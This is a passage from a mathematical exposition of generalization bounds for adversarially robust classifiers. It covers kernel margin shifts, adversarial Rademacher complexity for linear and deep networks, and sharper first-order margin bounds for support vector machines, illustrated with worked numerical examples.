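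The only inequality in the calculation is the one between the mean length and the root mean square length, and it loses little. For the two training points with K(x₁, x₂) = 0.5, the sum of the feature vectors has length √3 and the difference has length 1. The complexity for λ = 1 is the average of these lengths, 1.37, divided by 2, or 0.68, while the limit is 1/√2, or 0.71. If the two points coincide, the lengths are 2 and 0 and the complexity is 0.5. By the Khintchine-Kahane inequality, this is the worst case for any number of points, so the true complexity is always at least about 71% of the limit. A more careful calculation of this quantity could therefore reduce the complexity term by at most about 29%.

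Collecting the pieces gives a bound with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − η, every f with ‖f‖ ≤ λ satisfies

err(f, ε) ≤ Mₙ(f, λε + γ) + 2λB̄/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/η)/(2n)).

These are the constants of the standard margin bound in *lecture 13*, further notes from the same institute. The 2 in front of the complexity term comes from symmetrisation. The last term has a factor of 3 because symmetrisation yields the complexity averaged over all possible training sets, while B̄ describes only the observed one. Passing from the average to the observed value requires a second use of McDiarmid's inequality, with half the failure probability assigned to each use. When K(x, x) = 1 for every input, B̄ is 1 on every training set, so this step is unnecessary and the last term shrinks to √(ln(1/η)/(2n)). With 10,000 examples and η = 1%, this reduces it from 0.049 to 0.015.

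### Letting the data choose the norm and the slack

The result so far requires choosing λ and γ before seeing the data, but a classifier's norm is unknown until it is trained, and the best γ depends on the margins. Bietti and colleagues remove this restriction by applying the result to every norm limit λᵢ = 2^i and every slack γⱼ = 2^(−j), where i and j run over all integers. They give each pair (i, j) a share of the failure probability, with the shares adding up to at most η. By the union bound, the probability that at least one statement fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so all the statements hold together with probability at least 1 − η.

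For any f and γ, let λᵢ be ‖f‖ rounded up to a power of two, and let γⱼ be γ rounded down to a power of two. Then λᵢ < 2‖f‖ and γⱼ > γ/2. The statement for this pair covers f and has the threshold λᵢε + γⱼ. Raising the threshold to 2ε‖f‖ + γ can only increase the count, so the bound still holds. The complexity term contains λᵢ/γⱼ, which is less than 4‖f‖/γ, and the O(…) absorbs the factor of 4.

The 2 in the proposition's threshold thus comes only from rounding up the norm. The two-point classifier with norm 2 needs no rounding. When the points moved closer, its norm rose to 4.47, which rounds up to 8, so the threshold allows for 1.79 times the true effect of the perturbation. This factor approaches 2 only for norms just above a power of two. Bietti and colleagues mention in a footnote that a different C can replace the 2 in the threshold with a factor arbitrarily close to 1. For example,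 using powers of 1.01 instead of 2 for the norm limits reduces the factor to 1.01. Expressing the same norm then takes an exponent about 70 times larger, which adds about 8.5 to the logarithm inside the last term.

The published proof gives each pair of integers (i, j) a share η/((1 + 4i²)(1 + 4j²)) of the failure probability and incorrectly bounds the sum of the shares by η. The pair i = j = 0 alone receives all of η, and the sum over all integers is ((π/2) coth(π/2))² η, or about 2.93η. For η = 5%, the printed argument therefore establishes the bound with 85% confidence instead of 95%. Dividing every share by 3 repairs the proof and adds ln 3, about 1.1, to the logarithm.

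The definition of C contains a smaller error, using log₂‖f‖ where the proof requires the rounded-up integer i. At a norm of 1.07, log₂‖f‖ is about 0.1 and the corresponding factor of C is 1.04, but i is 1, so the factor should be 5. Each factor of C is at most 5 times too small, so adding ln 25, about 3.2, to the logarithm covers both. For practical failure probabilities, the O(…) absorbs both corrections, so they matter only when computing a numerical value for the bound.

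### Normalising first

A simpler approach avoids rounding the norm. Rescaling a classifier leaves its adversarial error unchanged, so one can replace any nonzero f with g = f/‖f‖. Since g always has norm 1, it belongs to the class with λ = 1, which one can fix before seeing any data.

Apply the steps above to that class, with a normalised slack γ̄:

1. If a perturbation of length at most ε makes y g(x + δ) negative, then y g(x) < ε, because g changes by at most ε. Hence err(f, ε) = err(g, ε) ≤ M(g, ε).
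2. A ramp that falls from 1 at ε to 0 at ε + γ̄ has slope 1/γ̄. Its population average is at least M(g, ε), and its sample average is at most Mₙ(g, ε + γ̄).
3. The worst gap between the two averages over the unit ball is at most 2/γ̄ times the ball's Rademacher complexity plus the deviation term, and the complexity is at most B̄/√n.

With probability at least 1 − η, then, every nonzero f in the RKHS satisfies

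err(f, ε) ≤ Mₙ(g, ε + γ̄) + 2B̄/(γ̄√n) + 3√(ln(2/η)/(2n)).

This bound can be compared with Proposition 1 by multiplying the margins and the threshold by ‖f‖, which leaves the count unchanged. Setting γ = γ̄‖f‖ turns the threshold into γ + ε‖f‖ and the complexity term into 2‖f‖B̄/(γ√n). The result is the bound of Proposition 1, except that there is no factor of 2 before ε and the logarithm does not depend on ‖f‖.

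Proposition 1 as stated also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. For example, C is 45 for a classifier of norm 1 with γ = 0.1. Multiplying the classifier and γ by 1,000 leaves the predictions, the normalised margins and the ratio ‖f‖/γ unchanged, but raises C to about 70,700 and its logarithm from 3.8 to 11.2. Normalising first removes this dependence.

The slack γ̄ still has to be fixed in advance, but there are ways round this with little loss in the bound. One can list k candidate values before seeing the data, replace η by η/k, and afterwards report the candidate that gives the smallest bound. Twenty candidates add 3.0 to the logarithm. To cover every γ̄ up to 1, one can round γ̄ down to a power of two, 2^(−j), and assign that value the share η/((j + 1)(j + 2)). Each share equals η(1/(j + 1) − 1/(j + 2)), so the shares for j = 0, 1, 2, … sum to exactly η. Rounding γ̄ can double the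 complexity term but does not change ε. When K(x, x) = 1, values of γ̄ above 1 are of no use, because no normalised margin exceeds 1.

Bietti and colleagues suggest reading the bound off a plot of the cumulative distribution of the normalised margins. For large n, the complexity term is negligible even with a small slack, and the height of the curve at 2ε approximates the bound. With fewer examples, the best bound lies at a larger normalised margin. The normalised form moves the starting point from 2ε to ε. On the ten example margins, a budget of 0.1 means reading the curve at 0.1 instead of 0.2, which gives 30% instead of 40%. For a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, this change also doubles the range of budgets for which the bound can be informative, because the threshold exceeds every possible normalised margin once ε passes 1 instead of 0.5.

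Theorems for linear classifiers often normalise in the same way. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) states a margin bound for weight vectors of length 1 and inputs of bounded length, which holds simultaneously for all margin widths. Its proof uses what the paper calls a separator instead of the ramp. Two functions of the score have a γ separator if a third function fits between them even after the score moves by up to γ. For example, the steps at 0, γ and 2γ can serve as the lowest function, the separator and the highest function. One can then replace a classifier with a similar one from a finite list, evaluate that one on the sample, and return to the original. Each of these two switches uses up a margin of γ, so the method needs 2γ in total.

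### Every budget at once

Both versions of the bound treat ε as fixed before training. Reading off results for several values of ε from the same plot requires a bound that holds for all of them simultaneously, which a small change to the proof provides. The modified proof uses a single ramp that falls from 1 at 0 to 0 at γ̄, instead of moving the ramp for each ε. It applies this ramp to y g(x) − t, where t is any threshold, so the class now contains every combination of a function g of norm at most 1 and a number t.

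When K(x, x) = 1, only thresholds between 0 and 1 matter, because above 1 the empirical margin error is already 100%. Letting t vary over this range adds the expected value of the largest possible −t·(s₁ + … + sₙ)/n to the Rademacher complexity. The best t is 1 if the signs have a negative sum and 0 otherwise, so the addition is half the expected size of the average sign, which is at most 1/(2√n). The complexity of the larger class is therefore at most 1.5/√n. With probability at least 1 − η, every g of norm 1 and every t ≥ 0 satisfy

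M(g, t) ≤ Mₙ(g, t + γ̄) + 3/(γ̄√n) + √(ln(1/η)/(2n)).

Setting t = ε bounds the adversarial error at every budget simultaneously, for a complexity term half as large again as before.

Because t can be any number, it may also depend on the classifier. If the trained g can be proven to have a Lipschitz constant ℓ smaller than 1, an adversarial mistake requires y g(x) < ℓε, so we can set t = ℓε, which is lower than the threshold given by the norm. The complexity term does not change, because it depends on the norm and not on ℓ.

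Bietti and colleagues first gave the bound in roughly this form in their October 2018 preprint, *On Regularization and Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. The preprint used the Lipschitz constant of f itself to bound the adversarial error by the probability of a small margin, then gave a margin bound that holds for every threshold. Combining the two gives an empirical threshold of γ plus ε times the Lipschitz constant, with no factor of 2. The proof took a union bound over the thresholds as well as over the norms and slacks, and left the resulting logarithmic factors unstated. The final version wrote out these factors and used the RKHS norm in both places, which introduced the factor of 2.

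### Other ways to measure the perturbation

Another measure of size could replace the RKHS norm if it also limits both how far the score can move and how well f can fit random signs. Bietti and colleagues point out that, for linear classifiers, this substitution covers an adversary who may change every coordinate by up to ε. Such a perturbation moves w·x by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so dividing f by ‖w‖₁ instead of ‖w‖₂ again gives the threshold ε + γ̄.

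The Rademacher complexity has to change too. If all d coordinates lie between −1 and 1, linear functions with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 have complexity at most √(2 ln(2d)/n). For a 32 by 32 colour image, with d = 3,072, this bound is about 4.2/√n. It now depends on the number of coordinates, but only through a logarithm. Bietti and colleagues leave open how to obtain similar bounds for neural networks.

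## Measuring the complexity of the perturbed classifiers instead

The margin shift lowers every training margin by ε‖f‖, even where no perturbation could lower it that far. An alternative is to build the adversary into the function. For each classifier f, define the worst-case margin

f̃(x, y) = min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of y f(x + δ).

An adversary can cause an error on (x, y) exactly when f̃(x, y) is negative, so the adversarial error of f is the probability that f̃ is negative on a fresh example. For a class F of classifiers, let F̃ be the class of their worst-case margins. The standard margin bound applies to F̃ directly. With probability at least 1 − η, every f in F satisfies

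err(f, ε) ≤ Mₙ(f̃, γ) + (2/γ)·R(F̃) + 3√(ln(2/η)/(2n)),

where Mₙ(f̃, γ) is the share of training examples whose worst-case margin lies below γ. The quantity R(F̃) is the adversarial Rademacher complexity of F. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, and Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*, introduced this approach independently.

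The worst-case count is never larger than the count after a margin shift, and it can be much smaller. For example, f(x) = exp(−x²/2) has norm 1 under the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, and a positive example at x = 0 has margin 1. A perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the margin to 0.88 at worst, while the margin shift lowers it to 0.5. The smaller count gives a better bound only if it outweighs the increase in complexity from R(F) to R(F̃).

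### Linear classifiers

For linear classifiers we can work this out exactly. Let F contain the functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ W. The most harmful perturbation points straight against the weight vector, δ = −yεw/‖w‖, so

f̃(x, y) = y w·x − ε‖w‖.

The margin shift is therefore exact. To find the complexity, write u for the average of sᵢyᵢxᵢ over the training set and v for the average of the random signs sᵢ. Then

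R(F̃) = E sup over ‖w‖ ≤ W of [w·u − εv‖w‖].

Among weight vectors of length r, the best one points along u and gives r(‖u‖ − εv). This is proportional to r, so the best length is W if the bracket is positive and 0 otherwise:

R(F̃) = W · E max(0, ‖u‖ − εv).

Since v averages to zero, this is at least W·E‖u‖, which is the ordinary complexity R(F). It is also at most W·E‖u‖ plus εW times the mean of max(0, −v), which is at most 1/(2√n), as before. Hence

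R(F) ≤ R(F̃) ≤ R(F) + εW/(2√n).

The upper bound does not depend on the number of input coordinates. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri prove the same upper bound in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, along with a lower bound of εW/(2√(2n)) on R(F̃). With 10,000 training inputs of length 1, W = 1 and ε = 0.5, the ordinary complexity is at most 0.01 and the adversary adds at most 0.0025. At a slack of 0.1, that addition raises the error bound by at most 0.05.

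This small increase disappears if all the weight vectors have the same length. It arises because the ball contains both long and short vectors, which the adversary affects by different amounts, and this difference can help the classifiers fit random signs. On vectors of length 1, the term −εv‖w‖ is −εv, which is the same for every w and averages to zero, so R(F̃) = R(F). A worst-case margin below γ̄ then means y w·x < ε + γ̄. The resulting bound matches the earlier normalised bound term by term.

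The same algebra works in the feature space of any kernel. If an adversary could move Φ(x) by ε in any direction, the worst-case margin would be exactly y f(x) − ε‖f‖. The margin-shift bound is therefore the worst-case bound for a stronger adversary who acts on the features directly. With a nonlinear kernel, most feature vectors this adversary could produce do not correspond to any input.

### Perturbations in other norms

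Yin and colleagues wanted to explain why adversarial training can generalize poorly. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images, can reach about 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on attacked test images. The attacks may change each coordinate by up to ε, so the perturbation has l∞ norm at most ε. The strongest such attack on a linear classifier with weight vector w lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁.

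For weights with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, where ‖w‖ₚ is the lp length, Yin and colleagues prove that

max( R(F), cεW d^(1/q)/√n ) ≤ R(F̃) ≤ R(F) + εW d^(1/q)/√n.

Here d is the number of coordinates, 1/p + 1/q = 1, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The adversarial complexity is thus never below the ordinary one. The extra term grows like √d when the l2 norm of the weights is bounded, and only a bound on the l1 norm removes its dependence on d.

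The factor √d only converts the l∞ budget ε into the l2 length of the largest permitted perturbation. For a 32 by 32 colour image, √d is about 55, so at ε = 0.01 that length is about 0.55 and the extra term is at most about 0.55W/√n.

Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST digits and found that penalising the l1 norm of the weights could reduce the gap between adversarial training and test error. They also found that the gap grew with the input dimension. Both findings agree with the theory. But the lower bound concerns the worst gap over a whole class of classifiers, so it does not prove that any particular trained classifier will do badly on new examples.

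Awasthi, Frank and Mohri extend the linear result to perturbations of limited lr length for any r ≥ 1. The extra complexity is at most

(εW/(2√n)) · max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)),

and their lower bound has the same form, smaller by a factor of √2. The dimension drops out whenever 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. Limiting the l2 length of the weights is therefore enough for l2 attacks, while l∞ attacks call for a limit on the l1 length.

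### Why nonlinear classifiers are harder

For a linear classifier, the same perturbation is worst for every positive example, and its negative is worst for every negative example. For a nonlinear classifier f, the worst perturbation δᵢ can differ between examples and depends on f. The short calculation for an RKHS ball no longer works, because it required the vector (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ Φ(xᵢ) to be the same for every f. Replacing each xᵢ with xᵢ + δᵢ makes that vector depend on f.

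Worst-case margins also tend to fall outside the RKHS. For the function exp(−x²/2) above, with ε = 0.5, the worst-case margin of a positive example at x is exp(−(|x| + 0.5)²/2). It has a corner at 0, where the adversary switches from pushing left to pushing right. Every function in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel is infinitely differentiable, so this margin function is not in the RKHS and has no RKHS norm.

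A crude bound is still available. Suppose the feature map is non-expansive and f has norm 1. Each worst-case margin then lies between 0 and ε below the ordinary margin. If we let these reductions take any values in that range, matching them to the random signs adds ε/2 to the complexity, which gives

R(F̃) ≤ B̄/√n + ε/2.

The extra ε/2 does not shrink as n grows. It adds ε/γ̄ to the error bound, so the bound is vacuous unless the slack γ̄ exceeds the budget ε.

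A more promising method uses covers. A cover is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is close to one on the list, and shorter lists mean lower complexity. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, use a lemma that makes covers compatible with an adversary. For any two classifiers f and g and any example (x, y), some permitted input x′ satisfies

|f̃(x, y) − g̃(x, y)| ≤ |f(x′) − g(x′)|.

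Suppose f̃ is larger than g̃, and let x′ be the worst input for g. Then g̃ equals y g(x′) and f̃ is at most y f(x′), so f̃ exceeds g̃ by at most y(f(x′) − g(x′)). If f and g are close at every permitted input, their worst-case margins are therefore close too, and a cover of F yields a cover of F̃.

Covering the perturbed classifiers is difficult because the cover must be accurate over whole balls of inputs, not only at the n training points. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for the class of all bounded functions with Lipschitz constant at most L. The minimum of such a function over a ball around x is also Lipschitz in x with the same constant, so allowing perturbations hardly enlarges the class. The paper shows that the complexity of the adversarial squared loss is at most twice that of the ordinary squared loss.

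But the Lipschitz class is so large that the logarithm of the bound on its covering number at accuracy τ grows like (1/τ)^d. The class contains the unit ball of any RKHS with a non-expansive feature map and K(x, x) = 1, so the covering bound also bounds the adversarial complexity of that ball, at order n^(−1/d) when d > 2. Halving this bound takes 2^d times as many training examples. Gaussian-kernel functions are much smoother than general Lipschitz functions, so their adversarial complexity is probably far smaller than the bound, but proving that requires a separate argument.

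### Networks with one hidden layer, and surrogates

For neural networks, even evaluating a worst-case margin can be hard, because it requires minimising a non-convex function over a ball of radius ε. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri describe the worst l2 perturbation for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If the input's norm is at least ε, some worst perturbation has norm exactly ε. A formula gives this perturbation once we know which units are on, off or exactly at their threshold at the perturbed input. But k units have up to 3^k such patterns, and the right one depends on both the weights and the example.

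Their general complexity bound for these networks contains the factor

1 + √(d(k + 1) ln 36).

With 3,072 coordinates and 100 units, this factor is about 1,055. Since the bound also divides by √n, canceling the factor takes more than a million training examples. The paper also gives a bound that replaces the factor with counts of the patterns that the training set can produce. Under further assumptions, one of those counts is at most k^(O(1/ε²)), which is still large when the perturbation budget ε is small.

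Because of these difficulties, both 2018 papers use a surrogate for networks, a simpler function that never exceeds the true worst-case margin. A bound on how often the surrogate is negative therefore also bounds the adversarial error.

Khim and Loh's surrogate is the tree transform, which gives the adversary a separate perturbation for every path through the network. A network with two hidden layers of two units each gets four differently perturbed copies of the input. The worst choice on each path has a simple formula, but the copies can be inconsistent with each other. For example, suppose a network computes 3·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x) using two hidden units. At x = 1, with label +1 and ε = 0.1, the true worst-case margin is 0.9. The tree transform feeds 0.9 to one unit and 1.1 to the other, and obtains 3·0.9 − 2·1.1 = 0.5.

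This loss of 0.5 is ε times 5, the product of the network's layer norms, which is a crude Lipschitz constant. The same product appears in one of Khim and Loh's error bounds for networks, where the adversarial term is ε times the product times the average slope of the loss at the surrogate's scores. Examples that the surrogate classifies confidently add little to this term because the slope is small there. Their linear bound for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), has a similar advantage over a margin shift, which applies to every training example. The bound adds ε‖w‖ only for examples whose worst-case margin is below 1.

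Yin and colleagues use a surrogate based on a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices that is solvable in polynomial time. The program's optimal value depends on the weights but not on the input. Their bound therefore counts training examples whose ordinary margin is below γ plus a fixed multiple of ε. This again shifts the margin, but with the optimal value in place of the norm. If the first layer's weights have bounded l1 norm, the complexity term has no explicit polynomial dependence on the dimension.

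Shifting the margin leaves the complexity of the class unchanged, but it needs a global Lipschitz constant, which penalises even examples that no perturbation could harm. Using the true worst-case margins penalises each example by the right amount, but the complexity of these margins is hard to bound. This also requires computing the margins on the training set exactly or bounding them from below, because an attack could overestimate them, making the count of small margins too low and the bound invalid.

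### Deep networks without a surrogate

*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao et al., 2024) credits the first bound on the true adversarial complexity of deep networks to an earlier paper by the same group, *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). That bound grows in proportion to the network's width. *Bridging the Gap* removes this factor by building, for each layer, one cover that works for every input the layer could receive under attack. The new bound matches a standard bound for unperturbed networks, except that it replaces B, the greatest length of a training input, with the greatest length of a perturbed input.

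Under an l2 attack, the perturbed input has length at most B + ε. A 32 by 32 colour image with pixel values around 0.5 has length about 28, so ε = 0.5 increases the complexity term by less than 2%. Under an l∞ attack, the length can reach B + ε√d, which is consistent with the √d lower bound that Yin and colleagues proved for networks.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard and robust generalisation have nearly the same complexity. This weakens the case for surrogates, but the evidence is a match between two upper bounds. Both bounds contain products of the layers' spectral norms and may lie far above the true complexities, so the match does not explain why accuracy fell from 96% to 47% on CIFAR-10. The proof also does not carry over directly to a Gaussian kernel, because it includes a factor that grows with the logarithm of the layers' dimensions, and the Gaussian feature space has infinitely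 many dimensions.

### Changing the margin or the weights

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, replace the ordinary margin with the all-layer margin, which is the smallest combined perturbation, applied to all layers of the network at once, that causes a misclassification. They scale the perturbation at each layer by the length of that layer's input. For a linear classifier and inputs of length 1, the all-layer margin of a correct prediction equals the ordinary margin.

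If two networks differ slightly in each layer, their all-layer margins at any input differ by at most the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding layers. The complexity therefore involves a sum over layers instead of a product. This limit is the same for every input, so it still holds when we take the minimum over a ball of inputs, and the adversary does not increase this part of the bound. This is how Wei and Ma avoid the lower bound of Yin and colleagues, which applies to the margin at the output.

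Their theorem requires the network to classify every training example correctly under every permitted perturbation. It also requires activations with a Lipschitz derivative, which excludes the ReLU. They also tried a training method that aims to enlarge the all-layer margin. It reduced the error under an l∞ attack on CIFAR-10 from 48.75% to 45.94% for one network and from 45.47% to 42.38% for a deeper one. These figures come from an attack, so they do not test the bound.

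PAC-Bayesian bounds also perturb the weights, but at random. They bound the average error of a random classifier by its training error plus a term for how far its distribution is from one chosen before seeing the data. The result applies to the trained classifier if the random changes barely affect its margins. For adversarial error, the relevant margins are the worst-case ones, and *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) identifies controlling their change as the key step. In the linear case, changing w by a vector of length a changes the worst-case margin by at most a(‖x‖ + ε), compared with a‖x‖ for the ordinary margin. Xiao and colleagues consider PAC-Bayesian bounds looser than those from Rademacher complexity.

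Shifting each margin by the classifier's sensitivity at that example is a compromise between a global constant and an exact minimum. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a Rademacher bound of this kind. Instead of the greatest sensitivity over all inputs, its complexity term can use a level that most inputs stay below, with the probability of exceeding that level added to the bound. The theorem concerns attacks that preserve meaning, not l2 perturbations of the input, so it does not directly improve the kernel bound.

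## What the bound says in numbers, and sharper forms of it

Under the normalised bound, the adversarial error is at most the share of training examples with a normalised margin below ε + γ̄, plus 2B̄/(γ̄√n) + 3√(ln(2/η)/(2n)). Evaluating the bound starts with the product Kα, which lists the scores on the training inputs. The squared norm αᵀKα is the sum of each αᵢ times the corresponding score, so computing it takes almost no extra work. Sorting the normalised margins then gives their cumulative distribution, a curve whose height at t is the empirical margin error at t.

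### A worked example

Take a Gaussian kernel with σ = 5 and a budget of ε = 0.5. The feature displacement is then at most ε/σ = 0.1, which replaces ε in the threshold. Suppose the curve has these heights (invented for the example):

| Normalised margin | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training examples below it | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 35% |

Suppose γ̄ = 0.2 and η = 0.05 are fixed before training. The threshold is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, where the curve has height 0.05. With n = 10,000 and B̄ = 1, the complexity term is 2/(0.2·100) = 0.10 and the last term is 0.041, for a total of about 0.19. So with 95% confidence, no adversary with this budget can cause an error of more than about 19% on fresh examples.

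If the same curve came from only 1,000 examples, the three terms would be 0.05, 0.32 and 0.13. They add up to 0.50, which is the error rate of random guessing between two classes.

Most of the bound does not come from the adversary. At ε = 0, the threshold is 0.2 and the bound for 10,000 examples is still 0.15. Raising ε to 1.5 increases the threshold to 0.5 and the bound to 0.34. Large statistical terms are typical of margin bounds. In *Which data-dependent bounds are suitable for SVM's?*, Steinwart describes the existing bounds as usually too large for real-world sample sizes.

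Two refinements lower the bound. The first replaces the count with the ramp average from the proof. This equals the average height of the curve between 0.1 and 0.3, because a margin's weight is the fraction of that interval above it. If the curve is straight between the tabulated values, the average is 1.9%, compared with 5% for the count. The second uses the smaller last term for kernels with K(x, x) = 1, which is 0.012 instead of 0.041. Together they lower the bound from 0.19 to 0.13, and for 1,000 examples from 0.50 to 0.37.

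### Choosing the slack

For the example curve, without the two refinements, the bound depends on the slack as follows:

| Slack γ̄ | Threshold | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The best slack is 0.3 for 1,000 examples and 0.2 for 10,000. For 100,000 it is 0.1, by a small margin (0.086 against 0.095). If the curve rises with constant slope s near the threshold, the sum sγ̄ + 2/(γ̄√n) is smallest at

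γ̄ = √(2/(s√n)).

The best slack therefore shrinks like n^(−1/4), so ten times as many examples reduce it by a factor of 1.8. At s = 0.5, the slope of the example curve between 0.3 and 0.4, the formula gives 0.36, 0.20 and 0.11 for the three sample sizes.

Picking the best row after training requires splitting the failure probability among the four candidates, which adds 0.022 to the bound for 1,000 examples and 0.007 for 10,000. A bound that holds for every slack at once is looser, so a short list of candidates is the better choice here. The version in *lecture 13* doubles the complexity term and adds √(ln log₂(2/γ̄)/n), which is 0.011 at γ̄ = 0.2 and n = 10,000.

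The factor of 2 in Proposition 1 would move the threshold to 0.2 + γ̄. Even if every other term stayed the same, the best bounds over the tabulated values would rise from 0.44 to 0.54, from 0.19 to 0.24, and from 0.09 to 0.13. Keeping the threshold at 0.3 instead would leave a slack of only 0.1 and double the complexity term.

Using one curve for several budgets requires the version of the bound that holds for all of them simultaneously. With 10,000 examples and γ̄ = 0.2, its complexity term is 0.15, its last term is 0.012, and the bound at ε = 0.5 is 0.21. The corresponding bound for a single budget is 0.16.

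### Why a faster rate is possible

The complexity term falls like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. This rate is too pessimistic when few training margins are small. For example, if one classifier, fixed in advance, makes no mistakes on n examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its true error by √(ln(1/η)/(2n)) with confidence 1 − η. This is 0.012 for n = 10,000 and η = 0.05. But a classifier with error p makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most exp(−pn). Its error is therefore at most ln(1/η)/n, or 0.0003, with the same confidence. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it allows for variation of about √(1/n) in the observed error rate, whatever p is, while the actual variation is only about √(p/n) when p is small.

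Extending this improvement to margin bounds took more than two decades. The results below concern ordinary error (ε = 0) and assume that the classifier has norm 1 and that feature vectors have length at most 1. If the maximum length is instead R > 1, γ̄/R replaces γ̄. M denotes the empirical margin error at γ̄.

The first such bounds for support vector machines came from Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor in 1999, according to the history in Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine is a linear or kernel classifier that training chooses for its large margins. If every training margin is at least γ̄, the 1999 bound on the error is of order

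ln²n/(γ̄²n) + ln(1/η)/n.

If some margins are smaller, the bound is M plus the square root of an expression of this order. So the fast rate was available from the start, but one training example with a small margin was enough to lose it.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, removed the factor ln²n from the second bound by using Rademacher complexity. At n = 10,000 this factor is 85, so its removal makes the main term about nine times smaller, constants aside. Their theorem for kernels limits the classifier by αᵀKα, as here, and uses the ramp average. But its constants are much worse than those above. With K(x, x) = 1 and norm 1, it adds

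4/(γ̄√n) + (8/γ̄ + 1)·√(ln(4/η)/(2n))

to the ramp average. In the worked example, the two terms are 0.20 and 0.61, and the bound is 0.83 instead of 0.13. The factor 8/γ̄ arises because Bartlett and Mendelson estimate the complexity of the scores from the sample and only then divide by γ̄, which magnifies the sampling error. Using McDiarmid's inequality after applying the ramp, whose values lie between 0 and 1, avoids this loss.

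### Bounds that adapt to the margin error

McAllester (2003), in *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds*, connected the two cases. In his bound the main terms are of order

√(M·ln n/(γ̄²n)) + ln n/(γ̄²n).

The first disappears when M = 0, and the second has the fast rate. Such bounds are called first-order. However, his bound has another term, of order √((ln n + ln(1/η))/n), which remains even if every margin is large. At M = 0, this term dominates unless γ̄ is below about (ln n/n)^(1/4), which is about 0.17 for 10,000 examples.

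Grønlund and colleagues replaced the leftover term with one of order ln(1/η)/n, plus a matching term inside the square root. Their bound improves on the 2002 rate when M is below 1/ln n (11% for 10,000 examples). For larger M, the 2002 bound remained better.

They also proved that little room for improvement was left. For suitable margins and sample sizes, some distribution and some classifier with no training margin below γ̄ have a true error of order ln n/(γ̄²n), with constant probability. No proof can therefore remove the logarithm from the fast rate. This lower bound concerns one badly chosen classifier, so a good learning algorithm might avoid it. A second theorem limits every algorithm. For any learning algorithm, there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/100, some classifier has a margin error below τ on the training set, but the algorithm's own classifier has a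 true error of at least τ plus a term of order

1/(γ̄²n) + √(τ/(γ̄²n)).

Without the logarithms, these are the same terms as in the upper bound.

### The bound of Larsen and Schalburg

Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, closed the remaining gap. Their Theorem 2 uses a universal constant c and inputs x of length at most 1. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of n training examples, every vector w of length 1 and every γ̄ from 1/√n to 1 satisfy

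P(y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ 0) ≤ M + c·[ √( M·( ln(e/M)/(γ̄²n) + ln(e/η)/n ) ) + ln(eγ̄²n)/(γ̄²n) + ln(e/η)/n ].

Here M is the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ̄, and the square root is 0 when M = 0. The bound matches the lower bound up to a constant factor for all M, γ̄ and n, and its dependence on η is also optimal.

The difference from earlier bounds is the factor ln(e/M), which replaces ln n. Since M·ln(e/M) is never more than 1, the new rate is at least as good as the 2002 rate for every M. The table gives the factor that multiplies 1/(γ̄√n) in the main term for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants:

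| Margin error M | 2002 bound | 2020 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.15 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The gains over 2020 are modest, and Larsen and Schalburg themselves say that one might call the improvement small in magnitude.

Their proof starts from the method of Grønlund and colleagues, who project each classifier at random into k dimensions and round the result to a grid of about exp(ck) points. A union bound over the grid adds about k/n to the error bound. The rounding moves a given margin by more than γ̄/2 with probability about exp(−γ̄²k/c). To make this probability negligible, the 2020 proof needs k of at least order ln(γ̄²n)/γ̄², which puts an unnecessary logarithm into the main term.

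Larsen and Schalburg noticed that rounding disturbs the population and the sample in nearly the same way, so most of the effect cancels in the difference between them. When all inputs have the same length, the chance that rounding disturbs an example depends only on its original margin. After some smoothing, this chance is a function of the margin with slope about exp(−γ̄²k/c)/γ̄, so the contraction lemma applies as it did to the ramp. The remaining effect is of order √(exp(−γ̄²k/c)/(γ̄²n)) instead of exp(−γ̄²k/c), so a smaller k, of order ln(e/M)/γ̄², is enough.

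*Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) extends the technique to classifiers that take a weighted vote among a finite set of simple rules. The weights sum to 1, so the l1 norm replaces the l2 norm. The result holds for margins above √(e ln N/n), where N is the number of rules.

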